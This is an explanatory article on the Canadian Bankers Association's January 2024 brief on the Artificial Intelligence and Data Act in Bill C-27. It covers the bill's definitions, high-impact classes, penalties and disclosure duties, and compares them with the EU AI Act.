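# The Canadian Bankers Association's position on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Bill C-27)

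## The bill, the association and the brief

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. The government introduced it on June 16, 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Canadian Bankers Association, which lobbies for banks in Canada, sent a brief dated January 6, 2024 to the House of Commons committee studying the bill. The association supported the aims of AIDA but wanted changes to its scope, disclosure rules, division of responsibility, enforcement and timetable.

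Bill C-27 contained two other proposed laws. Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the federal privacy law that governs companies, and Part 2 would have created a tribunal to hear appeals under the CPPA. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) traces both to an earlier bill that died in August 2021; the AI part was new.

### What the June 2022 bill required

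AIDA covered companies that built, supplied or ran AI systems in trade across provincial or national borders, but not federal government institutions. The main duties took up only seven short sections, 6 to 12, of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022).

Under those sections a company first had to assess whether its AI system was a "high-impact system". If so, it had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and monitor whether they worked. Harm meant physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to property, or economic loss, which matters most to a bank. Biased output meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. The company also had to publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister if use of the system caused, or was likely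 to cause, "material harm". Two other duties, on record-keeping and anonymized data, applied whether or not a system was high-impact.

The minister could order a company to hand over records, pay for an audit, and fix what the audit found. If a system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it.

The bill did not give companies a definition of "high-impact" that they could apply. Section 5 defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria "established in regulations", and section 36 left the federal cabinet to write those regulations after the bill had passed. Section 7 would have required a bank that used software to score loan applications to decide whether the software was high-impact, but in 2022 there were no criteria for making that decision. All seven sections relied on regulations for some of their content. Cabinet would also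 have decided what counted as "material harm", and Charland and colleagues point out that the bill never defined "serious harm" either.

Both labour and business complained about this. Siobhán Vipond of the Canadian Labour Congress, whose affiliated unions represent three million workers, objected that the bill left the definition to regulation and ignored harmful systems that might fall outside it, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). At the same hearing, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce asked for a better definition of "harm" and more consultation, since businesses could not tell what they would have to do. The bill left the definition to regulation so that it could change with the technology, which many of the groups the government consulted also wanted. Cabinet can amend a regulation much faster than Parliament can amend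 a statute.

In its brief, *CBA Recommendations* (2024), the Canadian Bankers Association asks that AIDA stay "principles-based" and leave technology-specific matters to regulation. It also complains that the Act's lack of clarity makes its effect hard to assess, and that too much of the enforcement regime is left to regulation. These positions are compatible if the statute sets thresholds and procedure while regulations handle technical detail, but the brief does not fully spell out that division.

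### The penalties

The bill's unclear duties mattered more because the fines were large. Under section 30, a company committed an offence if it contravened any of sections 6 to 12, obstructed the minister or supplied false information. On indictment, the procedure for more serious cases, the maximum fine was $10 million or 3% of the company's gross global revenue in the previous financial year, whichever was greater. On summary conviction, the simpler procedure, it was the greater of $5 million and 2% of that revenue. Three percent of revenue exceeds $10 million once revenue passes about $333 million, so the percentage would have set the maximum for any large bank. A bank with revenue of $20 billion would have faced a fine of up to $600 million on indictment.

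A second group of offences covered deliberate or reckless conduct. One was using personal information in an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from a crime. Another was making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm, or being reckless about that, if the harm then occurred. A third involved intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. Charland and colleagues give the maximum fines for these offences as $25 million or 5% of global revenue on indictment, and $20 million or 4% on summary conviction, again whichever was greater. Individuals could also go to prison for up to five years less a day, whereas breaching the ordinary duties carried no prison term.

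The bill also provided for administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a criminal trial, but left the amounts to be set by regulation.

Ulrike Bahr-Gedalia of the Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the Chamber's members had serious concerns about the criminal liability, which she described as unique in the world, and that some businesses might leave Canada over it. But the figures above are maximums, and section 30 gave companies a defence if they had exercised due diligence to prevent the offence. That defence would have protected a careful bank reasonably well once regulations had defined careful conduct, but until then the bank's lawyers would have had little guidance.

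### The November 2023 amendments

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that sponsored AIDA and would have administered it, drafted a large set of changes in response. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the text to the committee on November 28, 2023, with a letter in which he called the request for more clarity the most consistent feedback on the bill. The changes fell into five areas:

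- **High-impact systems.** A schedule to the Act would list seven classes of use, and a system intended for any of them would count as high-impact.
- **International alignment.** The definition of an AI system would move closer to that of the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies, and other provisions would come closer to the European Union's AI Act.
- **The AI value chain.** Separate duties for those who develop models, supply systems and operate them would replace the single notion of a "person responsible".
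- **General-purpose systems.** Systems adaptable to many uses, such as chatbots, would get duties of their own.
- **The AI and Data Commissioner.** This official, whom the 2022 bill made an assistant to the minister, would gain investigative powers in statute but would stay inside ISED.

Champagne argued in the letter that "it is pivotal that we pass AIDA now". Without it, he wrote, AI systems would stay unregulated in Canada for many more years, and expectations would be hard to change once the technology had spread through society. He added that legal uncertainty would deter investors.

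The argument has some force, since it is easier to build a bias test into a system before launch than to add one afterwards. But "unregulated" was an exaggeration, because ISED acknowledged in the guide attached to the letter that privacy and human rights law already covered the listed uses "to some degree". Passing the bill would not have ended the wait either, because most of its duties needed regulations before anyone could comply with them. Champagne did not estimate the cost of delay.

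Several witnesses had already reached the opposite conclusion. On October 31 the Chamber of Commerce urged the committee to let the CPPA go ahead while it consulted further on AI. Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of BlackBerry who founded the Centre for Digital Rights, wanted AIDA "scrapped completely". When a member asked, Vipond confirmed that the government had never consulted the Labour Congress on the bill.

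### The association and its submissions

The association represents more than 60 banks, which employ more than 280,000 people in Canada. Unlike most companies that AIDA would have covered, its members already answer to a federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). OSFI works to keep banks and insurers financially sound and sets expectations for how they manage risk. Its Guideline E-23 covers the risk of errors in the models they rely on. Much of the association's case is based on this existing supervision.

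The Canadian Bankers Association's part in the study of Bill C-27 began with privacy. The House gave the bill second reading and referred it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on April 24, 2023, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27*, the official record of the bill's progress. The House voted twice, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, because the Speaker had ruled that members would vote separately on the AI part. The committee began meeting on the bill on September 26.

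On October 24, the Canadian Bankers Association's *CBA Recommendations on Bill C-27 Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA)* (2023) supported many of the "key foundations" of the privacy law. Lorraine Krugel, the association's vice-president for privacy and data, appeared before the committee on October 31 to discuss the CPPA. In the one sentence of her opening statement about AIDA, she said that the association was still evaluating the minister's proposals and would send comments when the committee turned to AI. She could hardly have said more, since the text of the amendments was still four weeks away. The association set out its detailed case on AIDA in its brief of January 6, less than six weeks after the amendments appeared.

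Krugel nevertheless raised two concerns about privacy rules that the association also raises about AIDA in its brief. She warned that transparency rules could require too much disclosure, which criminals could exploit to get around controls against fraud and money laundering. She also objected that the CPPA's rules on automated decisions could cover too much, even an Excel spreadsheet.

In its brief, the association endorses the government's aim of responsible AI development and makes three main requests. It wants AI systems, and the categories within the Act, defined so that low-risk uses are kept out of the heavier duties. It wants companies to publish less about the risks of their systems and the steps they take to reduce them. It also wants a clear statement of who is responsible for what when several companies build, sell and operate the same system. Under "other considerations", the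 brief covers the meaning of serious harm and the duty to shut a system down, overlap with the CPPA and other rules, the Commissioner's lack of independence from the minister, anonymized data, and time to comply.

The brief is awkward to read beside the bill because it deals with two texts, the June 2022 version and the proposed amendments to it. The June 2022 version was still the bill before the committee, so the association addressed its recommendations to that text and marked where they applied to the amendments. The drafters at ISED had reused the old section numbers for new subjects, so "section 7" can refer to provisions on two different subjects.

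| Section | June 2022 bill | November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Measures for anonymized data | Telling people that they are communicating with an AI system |
| 7 | Assessing whether a system is high-impact | Duties before a general-purpose system first goes on the market |
| 8 | Measures against harm and biased output | Making a general-purpose system available |
| 9 | Monitoring those measures | Developing machine learning models for high-impact use |
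| 10 | Keeping records | Making a high-impact system available |
| 11 | Publishing a description of the system | Operating a high-impact system, including publishing a description |
| 12 | Notifying the minister of material harm | Keeping an accountability framework |

When the association supports removing section 6, for example, it means the old rule on anonymized data, which it thought would duplicate or contradict the CPPA. It is not objecting to the new duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

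### Two years to comply

The association asked for at least two years to put AIDA into practice, because the law would affect how companies design, buy and deploy AI systems and the penalties for getting it wrong were heavy. Krugel had made the same request for the CPPA in more concrete terms. She told the committee that large organisations need a long time to change their systems, that all of them would be competing for the same lawyers and technical staff, and that even printing new consent forms takes time.

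In its summary, the Canadian Bankers Association counts the two years from when AIDA has received Royal Assent, the final step in making a law, and most of the obligations have been set out in regulations. If cabinet had taken two years to write those regulations, banks would have had at least four years from the passage of the law. The request is fair in one respect, because nobody can build a compliance programme around rules that do not exist yet. But it is hard to reconcile with the minister's warning about delay, and the association proposed no interim duties.

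The Chamber of Commerce wanted 36 months for AIDA and the CPPA together, with the duties phased in. Phasing would have allowed simple obligations such as record-keeping to start early, whereas the association asked for one minimum period for everything. Section 41 of the bill let cabinet bring the provisions into force on whatever dates it chose, so either arrangement was possible but neither was guaranteed. The amendments added a grace period for general-purpose systems already on the market, but left its length to regulation.

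### How the bill ended

The committee held 34 meetings on Bill C-27 between September 26, 2023, and September 26, 2024, but never sent the bill back to the House. Committees normally work through a bill's clauses in order, and AIDA was clause 39 of 40, after the whole of the CPPA and the tribunal provisions. Prorogation on January 6, 2025, ended the session and all government bills that had not passed, including C-27. The November 2023 amendments never became law, nor did any of the changes the association requested in response to them in its brief dated January 6, 2024.

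In the next Parliament, the government returned to privacy first. Its Bill C-36, which would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, was at second reading by August 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada. The bill's long title does not mention an act on artificial intelligence.

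## Which AI systems the law should cover

AIDA would cover a bank's software only if it met the definition of an "artificial intelligence system," and most of the Act's duties would apply only to software that also met the definition of a "high-impact system." In its brief, the association supported the government's change to the definition of an AI system. It was less satisfied with the treatment of high-impact systems because it thought the Act did not separate low-risk tools from risky ones.

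### The definition of an AI system

The 2022 bill's definition of an AI system had five elements, and the November 2023 amendments changed all of them.

| Element | June 2022 bill | November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Works "autonomously or partly autonomously" | No requirement |
| Data | "Data related to human activities" | Any data |
| Technique | A genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning "or another technique" | "Using a model" |
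| Operation | Processes data | "Makes inferences" |
| Output | Content, decisions, recommendations or predictions | Any output, including predictions, recommendations or decisions |

The Canadian Bankers Association supported removing the words "another technique", which it thought could widen the law and lead companies to misdirect resources. The concern was reasonable, since those words extended a list of three techniques to any technique. But the amendment deleted the rest of the list too. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada explained in its guide that the new definition would apply regardless of the techniques and data behind a system. Even a technique not yet invented would qualify if it used a model to make inferences. Under the old wording, a bank could at least have argued that "another technique" meant another machine-learning technique, because courts often read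 a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it.

The word "inferences" was the only part of the definition that might have narrowed it. ISED introduced the concept to distinguish AI from other computing, but the amendments did not define "inferences" or "model". They did define "machine learning model", roughly as a digital representation of patterns that an algorithm has found in data, but the definition of an AI system does not use that term.

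A bank's statistical credit scorer is an AI system under both the 2022 bill and the amendments. To build one, the bank fits a formula such as p = 1 / (1 + e^−z) to the records of past borrowers, where p is the probability of default and z is a weighted sum of factors such as income, debts and missed payments. The bank then uses the formula to estimate each new applicant's probability of default. The 2022 bill covered the scorer whether it was machine learning or ordinary statistics, because the definition included "another technique". Under the amendments, the fitted formula is a model and the estimate for a new applicant is an inference.

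The second system is a spreadsheet that refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, because a manager chose that rule. Read literally, the 2022 definition included it, because the spreadsheet processes data about people, partly autonomously, by some technique, to make a decision. It probably falls outside the amended definition, since ISED wanted "inference" to exclude ordinary computation. This is uncertain because applying a rule to a case is also a kind of inference, and it is even less certain if the manager took the 40% figure from an analysis of past defaults.

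The third is a neural network that flags card payments as likely fraud. It is an AI system under both definitions, and the 2022 bill explicitly mentioned neural networks.

The spreadsheet is the only system whose coverage under the law changes, and the word "inferences" is the reason. The association could fairly welcome that result, but deleting "another technique" had little to do with it.

Other deletions widened the definition. The amendments removed the reference to data about human activities, so the definition would have covered a model that predicts flood damage to mortgaged houses from rainfall and elevation, which arguably processes no such data. The association wanted the definition to depend on a system's impact on individuals rather than on the data it processes, but the amendments did not add an impact criterion.

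This breadth would have burdened banks less than it seems. The amendments dropped the duty to assess whether each AI system was high-impact, and the only specific duty left for all systems was to tell people when they might mistake the system for a human. But the Commissioner could still order a company to hand over such assessments, so a careful bank would have kept making them.

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) seems to have misread the amendment. In a letter to the committee on March 1, 2024, it asked ISED to remove "another technique" from the amended definition, which no longer contained those words, and suggested replacement wording identical to the minister's. It also asked for a definition centred on software that is "able to learn over time". This would have been a much bigger change, because it might have excluded a credit scoring model that a bank trains once and then uses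 unchanged for years.

### The seven classes of high-impact use

If one could reasonably place even one intended use of a system in the schedule, the system was high-impact, whatever its technique. The seven classes were:

1. Employment decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal.
2. Decisions on whether to provide services to an individual, on their type or cost, or on their priority.
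3. Biometric information used to identify people, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind.
4. Moderating or ranking content on online platforms.
5. Health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices.
6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them.
7. Helping police and other peace officers do their work.

Cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation, after considering factors such as how severe and widespread the adverse effects might be and whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

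Several of the classes could apply to a bank. Class 1 includes software that ranks job applicants. Class 3 includes systems that judge from a caller's voice whether the caller is under stress, but not those that recognize a customer's voice to confirm identity with the customer's consent.

Class 2 matters most to banks because it covers their ordinary business. Approving a mortgage is a decision on whether to provide a service, setting the interest rate is a decision on its cost, and choosing which customer to help first is a decision on priority. The class refers to services "to an individual", so a model that scores loans to corporations would fall outside it. The schedule did not mention lending, but ISED plainly had it in mind. ISED justified Class 2 in its guide partly by the history of "red-lining", the practice of withholding services from people because of where they live. According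 to Mondaq's *The AIDA Companion Document*, the department's earlier explanatory paper on the bill had already named credit as an example of access to services.

The wording covered much more than credit, however. Before the full text appeared, Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman pointed out that the class in the minister's outline was not limited to "essential" services, unlike the comparable European category. The Chamber of Commerce complained that Class 2 could cover home maintenance and entertainment. Class 2 also applied to any use "in matters relating to" these decisions, so a system could be covered without making the decision or even influencing it much.

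The association accepted that a credit model could be high-impact and asked for distinctions within the listed classes. It did not ask the committee to remove lending, limit Class 2 to essential services or delete any class.

### Thresholds within a class

The proposed section 37.1 was a single sentence that let regulations "distinguish among different categories" of AI systems. The association objected that the Act did not define these categories and that the section did not account for the large differences in risk within a class. It wanted the Act to define the categories, allow different requirements within a class as well as between classes, and include risk thresholds to separate low-risk systems from those with a high risk of harm.

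Class 2 includes a model that approves or refuses credit-card applications, because it determines whether someone gets a service. It also includes a tool that decides the order in which a bank answers its phone calls, because it sets priority. If each system handled 200,000 people a year and made harmful errors in 1% of cases, the card model would wrongly refuse 2,000 people, some of whom would borrow elsewhere at a higher rate or not at all. The phone tool would make 2,000 people wait longer than they should. If the extra wait were ten minutes each, they would lose about 333 hours in total, which is a much less serious harm.

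Yet under the amendments both systems would have needed an assessment of adverse impacts, mitigation measures, tests of those measures, human oversight, an operations manual, records and a public description.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada anticipated the objection in its guide, acknowledging that risk could vary within a class. It wrote that the obligations were "intended to scale in proportion to the risks" and that a low-risk use would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". For the queue tool, that might mean little more than checking whether some groups of customers wait longer than others.

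This is a good answer for mitigation, since a company with fewer risks has less to mitigate. The amendments also required companies to take risk and the size of their business into account in their accountability frameworks, the written policies that set out who manages a system and how. But the duties to publish a description and write a manual do not shrink in the same way, because a company either does these things or does not. Regulations could have made these duties lighter for queue tools, but section 37.1 only said that they "may" draw distinctions. As the Chamber of Commerce noted, the guide had no legal effect and did not limit what cabinet could do.

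A threshold in the statute would have given banks a right to lighter treatment, rather than just an expectation of it. That matters because failing to perform a duty is an offence even if the system is harmless. Sookman made a similar argument about the bill as a whole. Its definition of harm had no minimum, he argued, so in theory a "scintilla" of potential harm could be enough, and he saw no reason why AIDA could not contain a materiality threshold. For comparison, he cited draft amendments to the European law that defined risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

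The association did not propose a threshold, which is the weakest part of its request. A threshold is also harder to write than the call-queue example suggests. If the queue tool puts profitable customers first, older or poorer customers may always wait longest. A customer calling to report a stolen card can lose money during a ten-minute wait. A threshold that exempted "call-queue tools" would miss both problems, while one based on actual risk would require the bank to assess the tool before claiming the exemption. The bank would then be judging its own system, with an obvious interest in finding the risk low.

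The federal government already grades its own automated decisions. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses 65 questions to give a project a raw impact score of up to 169, and sorts projects into four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, measure consultation and steps to reduce risk. A project that earns at least 80% of those points has 15% taken off its raw score. With a raw score of 100, for example, 62 mitigation points bring the result down to 85, while 61 points leave it at 100. The tool shows that graded thresholds are feasible. Its cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, which is a reason to put the scoring in a document that officials can revise rather than in an Act of Parliament.

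### What other groups wanted for credit

The Chamber of Commerce took a more aggressive position than the association. In its March 2024 letter, it asked the government to clarify that Class 2 covered only government services. A bank's card-approval model would then no longer have fallen under Class 2, and no other class covered credit. But in the same letter, the Chamber recommended redefining "high-impact" around consequential uses, meaning those with a material or legal impact on housing, employment, credit, education, health care, criminal justice or insurance. That definition would have made the card model high-impact.

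The two are consistent if the narrow Class 2 was only a fallback, but the Chamber did not present it that way. Another problem is that a class limited to government services would have applied mainly to software that private companies supplied to governments or ran for them, since AIDA exempted federal institutions. The consequential-use test is the better of the Chamber's two ideas, and it would have given the association much of what it wanted by covering the card model and excluding most call queues.

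Jim Balsillie, who wanted AIDA scrapped, thought coverage alone was not enough. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*INDU Committee Meeting*, 2023) that AIDA left out any right to contest decisions made with AI, giving credit scoring as an example. The amendments did not add one. They required operators of high-impact systems to let users give feedback on a system's performance, but a refused applicant who sends feedback has no right to a new decision. A right to have the application reviewed would matter more to that applicant than which side of a risk threshold the card model falls on.

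### The parallel request on privacy

The CPPA, the other half of Bill C-27, raised the same question of scope. It defined an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, and named rules-based systems and regression analysis among its examples. The CPPA therefore clearly covered the 40% spreadsheet, which the amended AIDA probably did not. If such a system made a prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a significant impact on someone, that person could ask for an explanation. The company would then have to say what type of personal information it had used, where that information came from, and the reasons or principal factors behind the result.

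In its October 2023 submission, the Canadian Bankers Association asked Parliament to change "assists" to "materially assists". It gave two examples of systems that should not need explanations: an online survey that recommends an ice cream flavour, and a system that contributes only one of ten factors to a decision. The ice cream example is weak because the CPPA already excluded such a recommendation for having no significant impact on anyone. The second example is better but incomplete, because one factor in ten can still decide the result, for instance if the bank refuses everyone with a credit score below 600 regardless of the other nine factors. A test of materiality would have to measure a system's influence on the result rather than count factors.

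The association's proposed wording for the CPPA also kept the phrase "or other technique" at the end of the list of technologies. Less than three months later, it welcomed the removal of nearly identical words from AIDA. It may have accepted the phrase in the CPPA because "materially" would already have limited that definition. If so, it could have asked for the same word in Class 2, where "in matters relating to" created the same problem, but it did not.

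### How the European Union treats credit scoring

The EU's AI Act also lists high-risk uses, in Annex III, but describes the financial one much more narrowly. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, summarizes it as covering systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems used to detect financial fraud. Article 6(3) then filters out systems that have a listed use but do not pose a significant risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the result as a targeted framework, in which the broad idea of essential services explains why the law covers the area, while the specific uses and the filter limit the duties to the most acute risks. This is close to the threshold within a class that the Canadian Bankers Association wanted.

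The EU's credit category would cover the card-approval model but not the call-queue tool, which does not assess anyone's creditworthiness. The two laws differ most on the fraud detector. Class 2 had no exception for fraud detection, so a system that blocks a suspicious payment could count as one that determines whether to provide a service. Elsewhere in its brief, the association asked for protection for such systems, but it did not ask for an exception from the class.

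Copying the European exception would have solved only part of the problem. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May 2026. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Commission interprets the exception as covering only systems whose main intended purpose is fraud detection, and not checks for money laundering or terrorist financing. This often makes no difference in Europe, because such checks do not usually assess creditworthiness and so fall outside the category anyway. It would have mattered much more in Canada, because a money-laundering check that leads a bank to refuse an account affects whether someone gets a service, which puts it within the wording of Class 2.

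The Chamber of Commerce argued that AIDA's high-impact systems were "materially broader" than the EU's high-risk ones. That is true for private services, but the EU's narrower credit category does not show that its law is weaker. A witness whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca considered the European thresholds stronger overall, because the EU also imposes requirements on systems that Canada would not have classed as high-impact. The witness pointed to uses that the European law treats as unacceptable, such as social scoring.

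The European rules for credit scoring do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for Annex III systems will take effect on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected by the delay. Until the duties take effect, there will be little experience of how well the credit category or the Article 6(3) filter works for banks.

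### Principles or categories

The association asked for defined categories and thresholds, but it also wanted a principles-based Act. The two requests can fit together if the thresholds describe outcomes. "A system that could cause an individual significant economic loss" is both a threshold and a principle, and it would still make sense if banks replaced all their current models. A statutory list of subclasses, with card approvals in one and call queues in another, would be out of date much sooner, and Parliament would have to amend the Act each time. The request to define categories of general-purpose systems is the hardest to reconcile with a principles-based Act, because those categories would have to describe kinds of technology, which the association wanted to leave to regulation.

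A smaller amendment would have met most of the concern. Section 37.1 could have required regulations to distinguish between systems by the probability and severity of harm, and exempted systems below a level set by regulation from specified duties. Parliament would have set the principle and left the numbers to cabinet. Banks would not have had the certainty they wanted when the Act passed, because they would still have had to wait for the regulations to learn how the call-queue tool would be treated. But they would have had a legal basis for objecting if the regulations treated it like a credit decision.

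## Disclosure, responsibility and the duty to stop a system

A bank might buy a fraud-detection system from a vendor that built it around another company's machine learning model. The system scores each card payment for the likelihood of fraud and blocks any payment above a set score. The bank then retrains the model on its own customers' payments and lowers the blocking score, so the system catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. If the system counted as high-impact because blocking a payment affects whether someone gets a service, the bank would have had to publish a description of it, deal with the legal consequences of modifying it, and shut it down if it caused serious harm under the November 2023 amendments. The association wanted changes to all of these duties.

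### What the bank would have published

Section 11(1)(f) applied to whoever managed the operations of a high-impact system, in this case the bank. The bank had to post a plain-language description on a public website of how it used the system, the types of output the system generated, the mitigation measures the bank had set up, and anything else that regulations required. It might have written that it scores every card payment, blocks payments with high scores, and has an employee review a block if the customer calls. The section did not mention the model's code, its training data or the score that triggers a block.

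The amendments had already reduced this duty. Section 11 of the 2022 bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would have required the vendor to publish a description as well, but the amendments only required the vendor to give the bank a manual.

A separate rule, section 7(1)(f), required the company that first put a general-purpose system on the market to prepare a description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks of harm or biased output. Section 8(1)(a) required anyone who supplied the system to give that description to its users, or to publish it if the system was available to the public. A company that licensed a chatbot only to banks would therefore have had to give the description to the banks but not publish it.

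In its brief, the Canadian Bankers Association asked the committee to remove mitigation measures from the disclosures required by section 11, and risks from those required by sections 7 and 8. If the disclosure duties stayed, it wanted an exception for confidential business information and for sensitive systems, such as those that prevent financial crime. The request on general-purpose systems could have hurt the association's own members. Section 7(1)(f) required the same description for every reader, so removing risks from it would also have removed them from what a chatbot supplier had to tell a bank. The association probably did not intend this, since it objected only to public disclosure.

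### The case against publishing safeguards

The association argued that criminals could exploit what companies published, that publication could reveal confidential information, and that the benefits might not justify these risks. It also thought that describing low-risk systems would waste resources.

The argument that disclosure would help criminals is easy to accept for detection rules. If thieves learn that a bank never blocks payments under $50, they will test stolen cards with $49 purchases. But mitigation measures under AIDA are steps to reduce the harm a system may do to people, and these are mostly separate from detection rules. For the fraud system, they might include testing whether false alarms fall more heavily on some ethnic groups, and knowing about that test would not help a thief.

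The two subjects sometimes overlap. Suppose the bank releases a blocked payment as soon as the customer replies to a text message. This is a mitigation measure because it protects honest customers, but knowing about it would also help a thief who had stolen a phone along with the card. The association was right about the danger of publishing measures like this one, but wrong to treat all mitigation measures as equally dangerous to publish.

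The bill protected confidential business information inconsistently. It defined this, roughly, as information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep private and whose disclosure would cause it a material loss or give competitors a material gain. The law firm BLG (2022) pointed out that AIDA had many provisions to protect trade secrets. However, those provisions mainly limited the minister's powers. Section 18 let the minister order a company to publish information about its compliance, but not confidential business information. Section 11 had no such limit, so a bank's ordinary duty to publish could in theory have required it to disclose more than the minister could order. The exception the association wanted would have fixed this. The risk to the vendor's secrets was smaller, because the bank only had to publish the mitigation measures it had established itself.

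The claim about weak benefits is the least convincing. Lorraine Krugel, the association's witness, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that some transparency rules in the CPPA could produce an equivalent of "cookie banner fatigue". But a cookie banner interrupts every visitor to a website, while only people who look for a description of a fraud system have to see it. Few customers would have read these descriptions, but journalists and consumer groups would have, and they could have asked why one bank tested its fraud alerts for bias while another mentioned no tests.

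### What labour and civil-liberties groups wanted

At the same hearing, Siobhán Vipond of the Canadian Labour Congress called greater transparency, consultation and information sharing the "number one demand" of Canada's unions, and said that AIDA fell short of it. She spoke two months before the association's brief. In June 2026, the congress's *Statement from CLC President, Bea Bruske, on the Federal Government's AI strategy* called for stronger AI laws and more say for unions in how AI is used.

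Banks can use similar software to look for employees who open customer accounts without a good reason. Publishing the exact triggers would help dishonest employees, but an employee who faces discipline after a false alarm needs to know that software raised it and whether a person checked it.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association also thought section 11 too narrow. In *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27*, Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv (2023) called the section "a good start" but wanted transparency duties for all AI systems, not only high-impact ones. Under these duties, companies might have to explain how a system reached its decisions, what data they had trained it on and how accurate it was. The submission's best argument is that people cannot complain about a process if they do not know it exists.

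Some of this disclosure would work for the fraud system. A bank could publish the share of blocked payments that turn out to be legitimate without helping criminals much. Disclosing training data is riskier, since a list of the fraud patterns in it would also show which patterns were missing. The group also demands that people be able to opt out of algorithmic decisions. That would make fraud detection useless, because a thief with a stolen card and password would opt out.

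### The "general account"

The association instead proposed a "general account" of a company's AI systems, similar to the one in section 62(2) of the CPPA. That section required a general account of a company's use of automated systems for predictions, recommendations or decisions that could significantly affect individuals. A bank could probably have complied by stating in a sentence or two that it uses automated systems to detect fraud, assess credit applications and confirm customers' identities. The minister or Commissioner could have obtained details of specific systems on request or through audits.

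The main problem is that the CPPA would have required banks to publish this account anyway, because most of their high-impact systems make predictions or decisions about individuals. If Parliament had accepted the alternative, AIDA would have added almost nothing to what the public learned about these systems. According to Tech Newsday's *Proposed overhaul of Canada’s private sector privacy law*, Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne already considered the CPPA's rules on automated decisions too limited in scope, partly because they did not explicitly cover profiling.

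Giving the details to a regulator makes sense for fraud detection, since officials can check a blocking score without revealing it to criminals. The amendments confirmed that the AI and Data Commissioner could demand confidential business information. But to audit a bank, the Commissioner needed reasonable grounds to believe that the bank had broken the rules or was likely to. Complaints are an obvious source of such grounds, but a one-sentence account would prompt few of them.

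Section 70 of the CPPA was a better model. It let a company refuse to give people access to their personal information if this would reveal confidential commercial information. But if the company could separate the confidential part, it had to release the rest. Under a similar rule in AIDA, the bank could have withheld the text-message procedure and published the bias test.

### Why lending is different

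The security argument is much weaker for a model that approves credit cards. Its mitigation measures might be regular bias tests and a human review of applications just below the cut-off. An applicant could lie about income whether or not they knew about these measures. The CPPA would also have let a refused applicant ask for the principal factors behind the decision, which would reveal more about the model than a list of safeguards does. Confidentiality is a somewhat better argument because a bank may have spent a lot on its testing methods, though a plain-language summary would rarely reveal them.

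Publication is also more useful for lending. An applicant who receives an explanation learns why the bank refused their application, but cannot learn from it whether the bank refuses similar people more often than others, or whether it has ever checked. Outside scrutiny of a bank's safeguards would also have mattered more because refused applicants had no right to a review. A committee member contrasted this gap with Quebec's law in a question recorded on openparliament.ca.

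The association's main request would have removed the requirement to publish mitigation measures for all high-impact systems, including those used for lending and hiring, although its clearest examples of danger involved security and financial crime. Its fallback request, an exception for sensitive systems, fit those examples much better.

### Publication and sharing by the government

The association also wanted to limit how the government could use information it had obtained from companies. Section 28(1) allowed the minister to publish information about an AI system without notifying the company or getting its consent. The association asked for notice, consultation and "some form of confirmation or resolution process" before publication, because the information might be competitively sensitive or highly confidential.

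The association did not mention the limits on the minister's power to publish information about a system. The minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system created a serious risk of imminent harm and that publication was essential to prevent it. Section 28(2) also prohibited publishing confidential business information. The minister could still have caused harm by mistake. For example, a warning to customers that a bank's fraud system was failing to check transfers to new recipients would also have alerted criminals, a problem the bank would have spotted at once if it had seen the warning first. It would have been sensible to request a few hours' notice, but not a resolution process, because the harm could happen before that process ended.

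Section 26 dealt with information sharing between regulators. The association objected that section 26(2) did not restrict further disclosure by the recipient. This was not quite right about the 2022 bill, which required the recipient to agree in writing to keep personal and confidential business information confidential, and let the recipient use it only to enforce its own Act.

The complaint was more justified against the amendments than against the 2022 bill. The amendments replaced the written agreement with a requirement that the Commissioner be "satisfied" that the recipient would maintain confidentiality. They also allowed sharing whenever the information might be relevant to another regulator's work, whereas the 2022 bill had required a likely breach of another law. They added recipients, including OSFI and the federal agency that collects reports on money laundering. Because the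 amendments made it easier to share information with more bodies, it was reasonable to ask for a confidentiality duty in the statute, although restoring the written agreement would have achieved much the same result.

### Who is responsible for a modified system

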